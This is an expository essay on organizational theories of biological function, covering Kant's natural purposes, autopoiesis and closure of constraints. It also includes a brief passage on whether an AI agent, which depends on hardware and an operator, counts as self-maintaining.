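# Organizational accounts of function and whether artificial systems can be self-maintaining

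## Functions, goals and self-maintaining systems

Organizational accounts of function are theories in the philosophy of biology about what it takes for a part of a system to be *for* something. On these accounts, a part has a function when it helps keep the system in existence and the system in turn produces and maintains the part. Philosophers developed the idea for organisms, but it is relevant to anything that might maintain itself, including machines.

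A heart is for pumping blood and a thermostat is for regulating heat, but the heart seems to have its purpose in a different way. The thermostat has its purpose because someone wanted a warm room and installed it to keep the room warm. If nobody cared about the temperature, it would be only a switch that opens and closes. The heart's purpose does not depend on anyone in this way. Philosophers say that the thermostat has a *derived* function, which comes from what someone made it for or uses it for, while the heart has an *intrinsic* function, which comes from its own organization.

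In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard classifies the functions of cars and computer programs as derived. A car is for carrying passengers, and a word processor for handling text, only because of the people who design and use them. He says the distinction matters for explaining purpose as a natural phenomenon. Tracing purpose back to a human user does not explain it, because the user's purposes also need explaining.

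### What a theory of function has to explain

According to Mossio, Saborido and Moreno's *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), a theory of function must account for two things. One is teleology, the explanation of a thing by what it brings about. "The function of the heart is to pump blood" seems to explain why animals have hearts and why hearts have the shape they do. This is peculiar because causes normally come before their effects, and a heart must exist before it can pump.

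A theory of function also has to explain normativity, because a function sets a standard that its bearer can fail to meet. A heart that quivers without moving any blood is failing at something, unlike a stone. The theory has to say where the standard comes from and why it applies to pumping blood rather than to the heart's other effects, such as its thumping noise, which few people think is what hearts are for.

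In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright offered a definition that tackles teleology head on. To say that the function of X is Z, for Wright, is to say two things:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z comes about as a result of X's being there.

Godfrey-Smith recalls in *Functions* that definitions of function in the 1960s ran to at least six lines and four variables, so the formula was strikingly short. It relies heavily on the word "because". Cummins objected in *Functional analysis* that if there is a sense of "because" in which the heart is there because it pumps, that sense needs analysis as badly as "function" does. When applied to a single heart, the formula also describes a loop, in which that heart's pumping helps to explain why that heart exists. Much of the later literature consists of attempts to justify this loop or to avoid it.

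### History, present role or organization

The selected-effect answer extends the loop over many generations. Hearts exist now because earlier hearts pumped blood and the animals that had them survived and reproduced. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) says, roughly, that an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain job, and it exists because they did it. This definition handles malfunction very well. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because disease does not change its ancestry. Millikan extends the idea to tools, words and customs, partly through a second condition under which a product can inherit its function from whatever produced it. A thermostat therefore has a proper function too, and it differs from a heart in the kind of history behind that function.

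Mossio and colleagues focus on a weakness that Wayne Christensen and Bickhard had called epiphenomenalism. If history alone fixes a trait's function, then learning that function tells us nothing about what the trait does for the organism now. A trait may keep its function long after it has stopped being useful, and a trait that has only just begun to help its bearer has no function yet. Godfrey-Smith tried to reduce the problem by counting only recent selection, but Mossio and colleagues argue that this just leaves fewer awkward cases, because function still depends on history.

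Bickhard imagines a lion that forms by chance from molecules in the air and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in the zoo. On the selected-effect view, the zoo lion's organs have functions but the other lion's do not. Since the past can affect the future only through the present, Bickhard concludes that a property that differs between two physically identical lions can have no causal effect.

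Millikan had already considered such a case, with a sudden double of the reader in place of the lion. She accepted that the double's heart would have no purpose and would only resemble a thing that has one, as fool's gold resembles gold. She has a point, because many ordinary properties depend on history. A scar, for example, has to come from a wound, so a perfect copy that didn't would not be a scar. Bickhard's argument therefore shows that selected-effect functions are not present causes, but it doesn't show that they aren't functions. The milder complaint is harder to dismiss, because physiologists who ascribe a function to an organ do seem to be describing how the body works today.

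Cummins's causal-role account uses functions to explain what a larger system can do, and sets aside the question of why the heart exists. His model is an assembly line. The line can turn out a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks are done in a certain order. The function of each station is whatever we cite about it when we explain the line's output. More exactly, x has the function of φ-ing in a system s, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, when x can φ in s and A adequately explains s's capacity to ψ partly by citing x's capacity to φ. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulation transports food, oxygen and wastes. "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong only because nobody ordinarily offers an analysis in which the noise matters.

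Someone could give a functional analysis of the circulatory system's capacity to throb audibly at various speeds, explaining it by the beating of the heart. Cummins answers that such an analysis is hardly worth having. A functional analysis is more interesting the more sophisticated the system's capacity is compared with the capacities of its parts, and here they barely differ in sophistication. He accepts that this makes talk of functions a matter of degree, and that this may disappoint philosophers.

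Mossio and colleagues argue that the causal-role answer under-specifies functions. It lacks a principled way to separate systems whose parts have functions from systems whose parts do not, so a hurricane seems to qualify because the movements of its small elements add up to a large pattern. Nor can it properly distinguish a part's function from its harmful or irrelevant effects, or from a lucky contribution. Millikan similarly objects that clouds function *as* producers of rain in the water cycle, but rain is not what clouds are *for*. She adds that Cummins requires a part to be capable of performing its function, so a can opener that cannot open cans would not have the function of opening them. Defenders of the causal-role view, including Carl Craver and Paul Davies, reply that a theory of function need not draw all these distinctions. For Craver, the choice of which capacity to explain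 rests on background assumptions from outside the theory. This position is consistent, but it treats the heart and the thermostat alike, since each has a function relative to an analysis that somebody finds useful.

Other philosophers have tried to supply the missing standard by tying functions to goals, using a notion of goal from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A state is a system's goal if the system compensates for departures from it. Survival then counts as a goal of an organism, and an organ's function is what it contributes to survival. A thermostat and its heater also meet this condition. But Mossio and colleagues, following Mark Bedau, argue that the condition also includes physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl meets it, though nobody thinks the marble has a goal.

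The organizational account keeps Wright's loop but locates it within a single living body. The heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells and wastes away from them and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. This keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart's tissue. If the heart stops pumping for good, it soon decays along with the rest of the body. So "why is it there?" and "what should it do?" have the same answer, which concerns the organism as it is now. Mossio and colleagues turn this into a definition with three conditions. Two cover the halves of the loop, and the third requires the system to have distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

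Cummins had raised a difficulty for theories of this kind decades earlier. Any effect helps to maintain some condition of the larger system. The appendix, for example, keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. Anyone who singles out one condition, such as staying alive, must therefore explain why effects that serve it should count as functions. Organizational theorists answer that the heart's own existence depends on the organism staying alive. A sceptic can accept every causal claim in that answer and still ask why ceasing to exist should count as *failing*, and much of the argument about organizational accounts concerns whether their defenders can answer this question.

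Mossio and colleagues expected their approach to cover artifacts such as thermostats eventually, but left them for later work, apart from a suggestion in a note. An organism both produces and maintains its traits. An organization of living people produces an artifact, but the artifact does not depend on that organization for its maintenance. Unlike a heart, a thermostat can last twenty years without being rebuilt.

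### How a candle flame maintains itself

Organizational accounts of function rest on the idea of self-maintenance. A system is self-maintaining when its activity helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist. The idea comes from physics and chemistry as much as from biology. A cup of hot tea cools to room temperature and then stays there, at equilibrium. A far-from-equilibrium state, by contrast, lasts only while energy or matter flows through the system. Sometimes that flow depends entirely on something outside the system. Bickhard describes a chemical bath that electric pumps keep far from equilibrium by feeding in chemicals from outside reservoirs. The bath does nothing to keep the pumps running.

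A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to keep burning. Its heat keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion and vaporizes wax, which supplies the fuel. Hot gas rises from the flame, creating a current that draws in fresh oxygen at the bottom and carries away the products of combustion.

Throwing water on the flame breaks the loop by removing heat faster than the burning can replace it. Once the temperature drops below the threshold for combustion, the reaction stops, the wax no longer vaporizes, and the current of air dies down. The remaining wick and wax could sit there for years, but nothing in them will start the burning again.

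A candle flame depends on conditions it does not produce, including wax, ordinary air and gravity, without which hot gas would not rise. When the wax runs out, the flame has no other way to keep burning. Mossio and colleagues argue that a system maintains itself relative to a given environment, by controlling some of the conditions of its existence, so self-maintenance does not require independence from the surroundings. Animals also need food and oxygen from outside. Whether a system is self-maintaining therefore depends on which of its conditions its own activity keeps up, and its reliance on an external supply settles very little.

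Their other example is Bénard cells, which can form in a layer of liquid heated from below. At first the heat only passes through the liquid, but past a certain temperature difference the liquid breaks up into hexagonal cells, in each of which billions of molecules circulate together. The moving molecules make up the cell, and the cell determines whether a given molecule circulates clockwise or anticlockwise. Mossio and colleagues count this mutual dependence as self-maintenance. It is a weaker case than the flame because the cells do nothing to maintain the heat supply.

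A candle flame is far from having purposes. The article *Living systems* remarks at its outset that nobody says a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. Mossio and colleagues accept that the flame maintains itself but deny that its components have functions, whereas Bickhard is willing to call any contribution to self-maintenance a function.

### What an AI agent consists of

A trained AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to an input. Processors, usually in a data centre, produce a response by holding the weights in memory and putting the input through a long series of calculations. An AI agent is a model plus an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. The program passes the model some instructions and a record of events so far, and the model returns text. If the text contains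 a command for a tool, such as a web search, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and repeats the process. The agent's memory is that record and any files it can write and later read. In ordinary use, none of this changes the weights. The processors need electricity and cooling for as long as they run, technicians replace the parts that fail, and an operator, either a company or an individual, pays for it and can stop the loop. The running hardware therefore seems closer to Bickhard's pumped bath than to the flame. If the power goes off, the loop stops, but the weights stay on the disk, and the operator can restart the agent a month later or copy the file to another machine.

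## Kant's natural purposes

The idea that the parts of a living thing keep one another in existence is much older than the organizational account. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) trace it to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who wrote about purpose in nature in the second half of *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), titled *Kant's Critique of Judgement* in an older translation.

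Kant is looking for a kind of purposiveness that belongs to a thing because of how it is put together, so he first sets aside its usefulness to other things. Pines grow well in the wide tracts of sand that the sea left behind when it withdrew from northern Europe, but this is no reason to think that the sand is there for the pines. The sand would have a purpose only if the pines were meant to exist, and we can't learn that by observing nature. Similarly, reindeer, driftwood and oily sea animals make it possible for people to live in the Arctic, but Kant doesn't see why anyone has to live there.

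### The tree

A man who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of a seemingly uninhabited country will conclude that somebody drew it, because wind, waves or animals are very unlikely to produce that shape. Kant calls the hexagon a purpose, meaning roughly a thing that exists because someone had a concept of it and acted on that concept. But the hexagon is a product of art, whereas a *natural purpose* would have to come about through nature and still be something we can understand only as a purpose. Kant's provisional formula in section 64 is that such a thing is "both cause and effect of itself", which he explains using the example of a tree.

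A tree produces itself as a species by generating another tree of the same kind. This continues the kind, but no single tree causes its own existence in this way. The causal loop runs across generations, as in the selected-effect theory of function.

A tree also produces itself as an individual, by growing. A sand dune gets bigger when more sand blows onto it, but a tree has to turn the raw ingredients it takes in from outside into wood and leaf, which it can't find ready-made in the soil. Kant calls the material that the tree adds to itself its own product.

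Finally, the parts of a tree produce and preserve one another, which is the sense of self-production closest to the organizational account. The tree makes its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. Kant also notes that a bud from one tree, grafted onto the twig of another, grows into a plant of its own kind. He suggests that we could regard every twig as a little tree living as a parasite on the rest. The parts are surprisingly independent in kind, but they still depend on each other to survive.

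### Why a watch is not a natural purpose

Kant admits in section 65 that "cause and effect of itself" is inexact. Ordinarily, an effect can't produce its own cause. The familiar exceptions depend on someone's thoughts. A house is the cause of the rent its owner collects, but the owner's expectation of rent was also the cause of the house. Kant sets two conditions for a thing to be cause and effect of itself without depending on anyone's thoughts.

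1. The parts must be possible, both in their existence and in their form, only through their relation to the whole.
2. The parts must combine into a whole by being cause and effect of one another's form, without an outside mind to arrange them.

A watch meets Kant's condition that the parts depend on the whole. Each wheel exists, and has its particular size and number of teeth, because of the watch it was made for. Any well-designed artifact meets this condition, because its maker had the whole in mind when shaping the parts.

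The watch fails the condition of mutual production. One wheel moves another, and each is there for the sake of the others, but no wheel produces another wheel, and no watch produces another watch. Kant adds that a watch does not replace missing parts, make up for defects in its original construction, or repair itself when it goes wrong. The cause of its parts is outside it, in the watchmaker. Kant concludes that a machine has only the power to move, whereas an organism has a "formative power" that it passes on to materials that lacked it.

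Kant says that artificial instruments can never have parts that produce each other, but he lists only things that watches don't do. Anyone arguing about machines today has to consider whether other artifacts could do those things.

Section 66 turns the two conditions into a definition. In an organized product of nature, every part is both an end and a means, and nothing is in vain. Kant observes that people who dissect plants and animals can't do without this assumption. He applies it even to skin, hair and bone. These might conceivably form by simple deposition, but something still has to gather the right matter, shape it and put it in the right place. Modern theories of function are more cautious, because they must allow for effects that serve no purpose, such as the noise of the heart.

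### A rule for judging organisms

Kant treats purposiveness as a *regulative* principle, one that guides how we investigate things, and not a *constitutive* principle, one that settles what the things are. He therefore does not conclude that organisms, unlike watches, have purposes of their own. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar organ should ask what it is for, and the question may lead to a discovery about how the organ works, but on Kant's view the discovery would not establish that the organ is for anything.

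In section 75 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that certain things could only have come from a cause that acts on intentions. This is a claim about the things, and whoever makes it has to prove it. The second is that human minds can only make sense of those things by thinking of such a cause. Kant commits himself only to the second.

Kant's reason is that he cannot locate the purpose anywhere in nature. The only purposive causes we know are agents who act on concepts. If we bring in God as the agent, we leave natural science, and if we then use nature's purposiveness to prove that God exists, we argue in a circle. If we say that matter itself has intentions, we contradict Kant's view that matter is lifeless. Adding a soul doesn't help. If the soul needs an organized body to work with, we have not explained the organization, and if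 it builds the body, it is an external maker, like a watchmaker.

But Kant also thinks that we can't explain organisms by mechanism alone. Human understanding explains a whole by starting with the parts and their forces, and this doesn't show us why the parts should come together in just this form. We can make sense of the form only by supposing that an idea of the whole guided them. Kant allows that an understanding that grasped the whole first might find mechanical causes sufficient. So when he says that no human being can hope to understand the production of even a blade of grass through mechanical causes, he is describing a limit on human explanation and leaving open whether the grass is a mechanism.

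*With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a recent preprint on Kant and the organizational account, raises the question of why parts that produce each other shouldn't count as just a complicated mechanism. It notes that parts influence each other and the whole in non-living things too, as in the nuclear fusion inside the sun. Its proposed answer is that Kant never fully gave up the model of the artifact. He thought that the mutual production in an organism displays a form, that such a form depends on an idea of the whole, and that such ideas belong to makers.

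Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, explain this historically. The philosopher Christian Wolff, who coined the word "teleology", had treated purposes as the intentions of God. Kant still defined a purpose as something intended, but his theory of knowledge prevented him from appealing to God as an explanation. He therefore seems to have had little choice but to treat purpose as a rule for judging.

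### Whether modern theories can drop the restriction

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that they can. They call Kant's middle position unstable because he requires us to think of organisms as self-organizing purposes but declines to say whether they are. They try to resolve this with two things Kant lacked.

Weber and Varela draw on the science of self-organization, in particular *autopoiesis*, a term that Varela and Humberto Maturana introduced for a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary. The standard example is a living cell, whose metabolism makes the membrane that holds the metabolism together. Weber and Varela take this to be an empirical account of how matter can organize itself without outside coordination.

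The other comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who described life as always at risk and having to keep itself going. Jonas starts from the fact that we are living bodies before we are scientists. Each of us knows from our own experience what it is to want to go on existing, so we can recognize the same thing in a bacterium that swims away from a chemical repellent. Combining the two, Weber and Varela conclude that purpose is a real feature of organisms and that Kant was wrong to deny that organisms could be coherently explained.

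I don't think the appeal to Jonas does as much as they need.

Kant had already said that we judge organisms by a distant analogy with our own purposive action. Jonas improves the analogy by replacing deliberate planning, which a bacterium doesn't do, with the urge to stay alive. But he still infers from the human case to the bacterium, and Kant could accept this as one more regulative principle.

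The argument then depends on autopoiesis alone, and the theory's history makes that awkward. Gambarotto and Nahas recount that Maturana and Varela originally opposed teleology and treated talk of purpose as a heuristic, a convenient aid to investigation. Varela changed his mind after he discovered Jonas. The theory's description of the cell was compatible with both views, so it can't be used to decide between them.

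Historians of philosophy have a different complaint. Zammito (2006), in *Teleology then and now*, writes that Kant "simply cannot be refashioned into a naturalist", meaning someone who counts purposes among the things natural science describes. On Zammito's reading, Kant lowered the claims to knowledge made by the life sciences of his day. Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, likewise reads Kant as arguing that we cannot know teleological judgments about living things to be true.

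Historians also disagree about whether German biologists after Kant kept to his regulative limits. Timothy Lenoir described a school that worked within them, and Weber and Varela rely on his account. Zammito and Robert Richards hold that German biologists around 1800 had to break with Kant before they could treat organisms as really self-organizing.

If the historians are right, Weber and Varela can't claim to be finishing what Kant started, a claim they rely on. They say that Kant anticipated the definition of autopoiesis "almost literally", and that his last notebooks were moving towards the living body as the basis of knowledge. Even so, their view that organisms have purposes could be true without being Kantian at all.

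Gambarotto and Nahas insist that theories which make purpose a part of nature, such as Weber and Varela's, depart from Kant, but this does not make them opponents of such theories. They think that the many biologists and philosophers who treat purpose as a heuristic, and cite Kant in support, depart from him too. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought that Darwin had solved Kant's problem, since natural selection explains the appearance of design without a designer. But a heuristic is optional, and Kant said that we *have* to think of organisms as purposes. Anyone who keeps this requirement must explain why we have to think this way. The explanation could rest on Kant's whole theory of reason, or it could be a hypothesis about human psychology, and Gambarotto and Nahas find that modern defenders of the requirement have not made the case for either.

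They would like biologists to take the naturalistic option more seriously, partly because natural selection addresses only half of Kant's problem. It can explain why parts suit the whole they belong to, but not how parts produce and maintain one another, because selection can only act on organisms whose parts already do this.

Huneman (2017), in *Kant's Concept of Organism Revisited*, proposes Kant's two conditions as a framework for uniting biologists who emphasize adaptation with those who emphasize development, while leaving purposiveness regulative. Gambarotto and Nahas object that he equates self-organization with development. In Kant's example of a tree, development covers the tree's growth but leaves out much of how its parts sustain each other from day to day.

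Kant's argument for the restriction depends on his assumption that a purpose requires a concept in somebody's mind. A theorist who rejects this assumption can drop the restriction, but then needs another explanation of why mutual production amounts to purpose.

Mossio and Bich keep Kant's idea that the parts of an organism produce and maintain each other, and the division it supports between physical systems with no purposes, artifacts with derived purposes, and organisms with intrinsic ones. They identify an organism's goal with the conditions of its existence that its own activity helps to maintain. This does not require an effect to come before its cause, because the heart's beating today helps to maintain the heart tomorrow.

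Organizational accounts replace Kant's idea of the whole, which he could place only in the mind of whoever was judging the organism, with the dependence of the parts on one another. They describe this dependence more exactly as closure of constraints. They also treat purpose as a fact about how certain systems are organized, whereas Kant gave it only a regulative status. This creates a difficulty that Kant did not have, because there should then be a fact about whether a candle flame has a purpose. Mossio and Bich leave that question open.

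## Closure of constraints

Kant's remark that the parts of a tree produce one another is too loose to test. Rain, rivers, the sea and clouds also produce one another, but people don't consider the weather an organism. In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, Montévil and Mossio (2015) try to specify exactly how the parts of an organism must depend on one another. They distinguish *processes*, the changes that consume, alter or produce things, from *constraints*, which steer a process without being changed by it. In their theory, an organism's constraints maintain one another.

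### What makes something a constraint

Suppose that A turns into B. Write A → B for this change, and A′ → B′ for the same change under the influence of some object C. Then C is a constraint on A → B at the time scale τ if and only if two conditions hold at τ:

1. A′ → B′ differs from A → B as far as B is concerned.
2. The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same through A′ → B′.

In words, C affects the process, and the process leaves C as it was.

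An enzyme meets both conditions. It speeds up a reaction, and although it changes briefly when it binds to the reacting molecule, it is back in its original state when the reaction ends. Blood vessels meet them too. Without vessels, oxygen would spread through the body by diffusion. The vessels carry it close to every cell and keep their shape while doing so.

Constraints usually affect processes that physics and chemistry would allow without them. Without its enzyme, a reaction might take centuries, which is too slow to be useful to a cell. Constraints don't supply the energy or matter for the process, since that would use them up.

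Montévil and Mossio address the apparent counterexample of the heart, which seems to give energy to the blood, by distinguishing the process from the constraint. The process is the conversion of chemical energy in the heart's muscle cells into the motion of the blood. The constraint is the heart's architecture, meaning the contractile fibres, the shape of the chambers and the tissue that conducts the electrical signal. A single beat uses up fuel but leaves the architecture almost unchanged.

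### From dependence to closure

Constraints wear out over longer periods, and something has to replace or repair them. Let C₁ be a constraint on A₁ → B₁ at the scale τ₁. Then C₁ *depends on* C₂ if C₂ is a constraint, at some scale τ₂, on a process A₂ → C₁ that produces the aspects of C₁ that make it a constraint. That is, C₂ constrains how C₁ is made or repaired. For example, cells make an enzyme by reading a strand of messenger RNA with a ribosome. Neither the strand nor the ribosome is used up, so the enzyme depends on both.

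The dependence is *direct* if the process that C₂ steers is the last to contribute to at least one relevant aspect of C₁. Messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of an enzyme the cell produces. It affects the enzyme's final shape only indirectly, because the new protein still has to mature under the influence of other proteins.

Write Cⱼ ⇒ Cᵢ for "Cᵢ depends on Cⱼ". A set S of constraints is closed if:

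1. for every Cᵢ in S, there is another member Cⱼ such that Cⱼ ⇒ Cᵢ directly;
2. for every Cᵢ in S, there is another member Cₖ such that Cᵢ ⇒ Cₖ, directly or indirectly;
3. S cannot be split into two closed sets.

In a closed set of constraints, each constraint depends on another member for its upkeep and helps maintain another member. The definition excludes sets that can be split into separate systems, so two unconnected bacteria do not count as one system.

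### A cell with three constraints

An imaginary, very simple cell has a membrane made of fatty molecules (lipids), an enzyme that helps make the lipids, and a template, a strand of RNA that fixes the order of the amino acids in the enzyme. The raw materials for lipids and enzymes are plentiful, but the building blocks of the template are scarce and would drift apart without the membrane to hold them together. A real cell needs ribosomes and much else, and the times below are round figures for illustration.

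| Constraint | Process it channels | Unchanged over | Decays over | Depends on | Helps to renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Building blocks → template | Ten minutes, while a template forms | Days | Enzyme | Template |
| Enzyme | Raw materials → lipids | A fraction of a second, during one reaction | Hours | Template | Membrane |
| Template | Amino acids → enzyme | A minute, while an enzyme forms | An hour | Membrane | Enzyme |

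Each row names another member of the set under "depends on" and another under "helps to renew". The dependences are direct, because each constraint acts on the last step in the making of the next. The set can't be split either, since a closed set needs at least two members and three constraints don't divide into two such sets. The cell is therefore closed. (New templates also copy their sequence from old ones, but the definition requires dependence on a *different* constraint, and the membrane meets that requirement.)

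The table also illustrates the less obvious claim that closure must combine slow and fast dependence. The enzyme acts in a fraction of a second but takes a minute to make, while the membrane does its work over ten minutes and is renewed by reactions that each finish almost at once. When the constraints in a ring work at different speeds, some steps must go from fast to slow and others from slow to fast, because the ring returns to its starting point. Fast reactions can maintain a slow structure only if they continue at a steady rate, so a single burst of lipid production would not maintain the membrane.

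Removing the template ends closure immediately, because the enzyme no longer depends on any member of the set. The cell takes longer to fail, since the remaining enzymes go on making lipids for some hours and the membrane lasts for days before it leaks.

Suppose instead that an experimenter takes away the template and adds fresh enzyme every hour. The membrane might now last indefinitely, but the set is still not closed, because the enzyme comes from outside. A system can therefore persist, with all its parts working, and still lack closure.

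The example is unusually fragile because it consists of a single loop. In real organisms, many constraints depend on the same membrane or ribosomes, and the loops overlap.

### Cycles, feedback and isolation

*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) lists other circular arrangements that writers have mistaken for closure, including feedback loops, recursive algorithms and biochemical cycles.

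In the water cycle, sea water becomes cloud, cloud becomes rain, and rain becomes river. The cloud is material for the river, not a constraint that steers the river's formation and survives unchanged. Montévil and Mossio conclude that the sun and the ground constrain the whole cycle from outside. Critics deny that the definition excludes simple physical systems this neatly, but it does explain why a cycle alone isn't enough for closure.

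Feedback control is closer to closure because one part regulates another. *Biological Organization*, a short book on the subject, describes a common case in cells, in which a chain of reactions ends in a product N. When N builds up, it attaches to the enzyme that starts the chain and switches the enzyme off, so production falls. N and the enzyme affect each other, but N does nothing to make or repair the enzyme. Similarly, a thermostat and a heater influence each other for years without either one maintaining the other. According to *The Triadic Principle of Biology*, two items that influence each other form a closed organization only if together they produce and maintain the constraints that make their own operation possible.

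A closed organization, like any self-maintaining system, still needs energy and matter from outside. Without them, its constraints would have no processes to steer and could not be renewed. It can also rely on constraints it does not maintain. For example, a rock that the cell does nothing to maintain may help to preserve the membrane by sheltering the cell from sunlight.

### Autopoiesis and the work-constraint cycle

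The Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela developed autopoiesis in the early 1970s as a theory of what makes something alive. The molecules in a cell come and go, but the pattern in which they produce one another persists, and they held that this pattern makes the cell a living individual. A cell must be such an individual to do anything else, including reproduce.

Montévil and Mossio accept that organisms produce themselves but object that the theory does not specify which constituents must be closed, or how their closure relates to the flow of energy and matter. Without these details, it is hard to say what distinguishes a cell from any other circular chain of transformations. They take part of their answer from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that closure is among the causes that bring about changes, not among the materials that undergo them.

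The connection with energy comes from Stuart Kauffman, who borrowed a definition of work as the constrained release of energy. A cylinder, for example, makes expanding hot gas push a piston instead of spreading in all directions. Work therefore requires constraints, which usually take work to build. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) recounts Kauffman's view that cells build most of their own constraints with the work those constraints make possible. He called this the work-constraint cycle. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) gives a minimal version in which each of three constraints directs the release of energy that builds the next, and the third rebuilds the first. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) observes that a car also does work by constraining the release of energy but does not construct its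 own constraints.

Kauffman's cycle has the same structure as the ring of membrane, enzyme and template. Montévil and Mossio add the time scales, which explain how something can be a stable cause of one process and the product of another. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* attributes constraint closure to every set of molecules that collectively catalyse one another's formation, whereas Montévil and Mossio leave open whether any non-living chemical system has it.

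### Whether closure is a cause in its own right

Before the formal definitions appeared, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) argued in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* that closure is an *emergent causal regime*, a way of causing things that physical and chemical processes alone do not provide. They were replying to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if the properties of a thing's parts fix a higher-level property, the parts are enough to produce whatever that property seems to cause, so the property adds no causal influence of its own.

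Mossio and colleagues concede that a whole has no powers beyond those of its parts *in their actual arrangement*, but they say this arrangement has powers that the same parts would lack if they were separate. A wheel, for example, can roll, but its molecules couldn't do so if they were scattered over the floor. A constraint is an arrangement of this kind that acts on the processes around it without being used up by them. A description that listed only the processes would make the coordination of thousands of reactions look like an extremely improbable accident, because it would leave out the constraints.

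This answers Kim partly by claiming less than he denied. A reductionist can agree that arrangement matters, and Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that every chemical bond is emergent in their sense. They also don't claim that an organism as a whole acts on its own parts, which is the kind of causation philosophers find most suspicious. So emergence does little to distinguish organisms from wheels. That distinction has to rest on the mutual dependence of an organism's constraints, and it could do so even if Kim were right.

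### Who sets the time scale and the limits

An amoeba's outer membrane is a constraint on what enters and leaves the cell. Over a longer period it is the product of continual repair, as *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* points out. If a biologist's choice of time scale determines whether the membrane counts as a constraint or a product, closure might seem to depend on that choice too.

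Montévil and Mossio use the characteristic time of the process itself as the scale. For example, if a disturbance to the process decays in proportion to e^(−t/τ), then τ is measured rather than chosen. An object must both affect the process and remain unchanged at the *same* τ, so nobody can pick a convenient scale for each condition separately.

Whether something is a constraint depends on which process is being described. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, is not a constraint on a reaction that consumes it. But it is a constraint on the longer process that transfers energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, because the cell recharges the ATP, which ends up as it started. Both descriptions are correct, and once the process is specified, whether something is a constraint on it is not a matter of opinion. A claim of closure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies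 which processes it covers.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes that investigators state the phenomenon, the time window and the supposed boundary, then repeat the analysis with other plausible choices. A closed set that appears under only one of these choices is probably an artefact of the description. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) instead looks for closure among processes, so it doesn't matter when a constraint turns into a process. But candles, tornadoes and the water cycle then have closure too. This approach may suit a study of how life began, but it doesn't help distinguish organisms from everything else.

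In principle, the closed set of constraints is the system, and a constraint that only maintains others in the set, or is only maintained by them, belongs to the environment. Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the best available description, because smaller sets, such as a heart and lungs, can be mutually dependent without being an organism.

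That rule may include too much. Organisms often depend on one another, so the largest closed set might be a pair of symbiotic partners, or a whole village in which some people hunt and others cook. The requirement of direct dependence is supposed to exclude the village, because other processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anyone's body. Montévil and Mossio assume this and leave the details for later. Whether a dependence is direct is also less clear-cut under their rules, because a biologist may group constraints on successive steps into one, particularly when they work at the same speed. If messenger RNA and the proteins that help the enzyme to mature count as one constraint, an indirect dependence becomes a direct one.

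They have a better answer for the cells of an animal's body. A single cell in the wall of a blood vessel makes no noticeable difference to the flow of blood, so the wall constrains the flow but the cell doesn't. The body's closure holds among tissues and organs, and each cell can have its own closure nested within the body's.

### Degrees of closure

Symbiotic partners are harder to separate because each may depend directly on the other. Under the strict definition, the two together form a single closed system. Montévil and Mossio propose a graded measure to recover the boundary between them.

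For a volume V that starts small inside one partner, K(V) is the number of dependences within V that belong to the larger closed network. As V grows, K(V) can only rise or stay level. The increase δK from each added bit of volume rises as V takes in more of the first partner, peaks when V includes all of it, and drops sharply once V extends beyond it. This drop marks the boundary, and δK rises again when V reaches the other partner. The full measure, δK(V, l), also sorts the dependences by their spatial extent l, which separates the functions the partners share from those inside each one.

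Montévil and Mossio call this the *tendency to closure*. They conjecture that it is higher for a free-living cell with a nucleus than for a cell in an animal's body, and higher for a bacterium than for a biofilm, the layer that many bacteria form together. They have not measured it, and it isn't obvious how anyone would, because the count depends on how finely one divides an organism into constraints. Someone who lists every enzyme separately will find far more dependences than someone who lists "metabolism", so comparisons make sense only at a fixed level of detail.

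The measure shows how dense the dependences are in a region, but a given set of constraints is still either closed or not. *A Matter of Time* would replace that yes-or-no answer with a profile of the evidence, covering whether each constraint matters, whether the system can regenerate it, how it depends on outside help and how robust the result is. For the cell that receives fresh enzyme every hour, the profile would show that the enzyme matters and that the cell can't make it, which is more informative than "not closed". But a graded profile is compatible with a sharp definition, because evidence can be partial even if closure is all or nothing.

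Another way to handle doubtful cases is to treat closure of constraints as a model rather than a definition. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, compares it to the deliberately simplified models that scientists use to guide more specific ones. Following the biologist Richard Levins, who held that a model can't be general, realistic and precise at once, Rider suggests that closure gains generality by giving up detail. On this view, biologists should judge it by the experiments and models it leads to, and a few odd systems that fit it do little harm. This is a reasonable defence of closure as a tool for biology, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular object has functions of its own, because a model can be fruitful without settling that question.

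## How closure is said to ground functions, norms and goals

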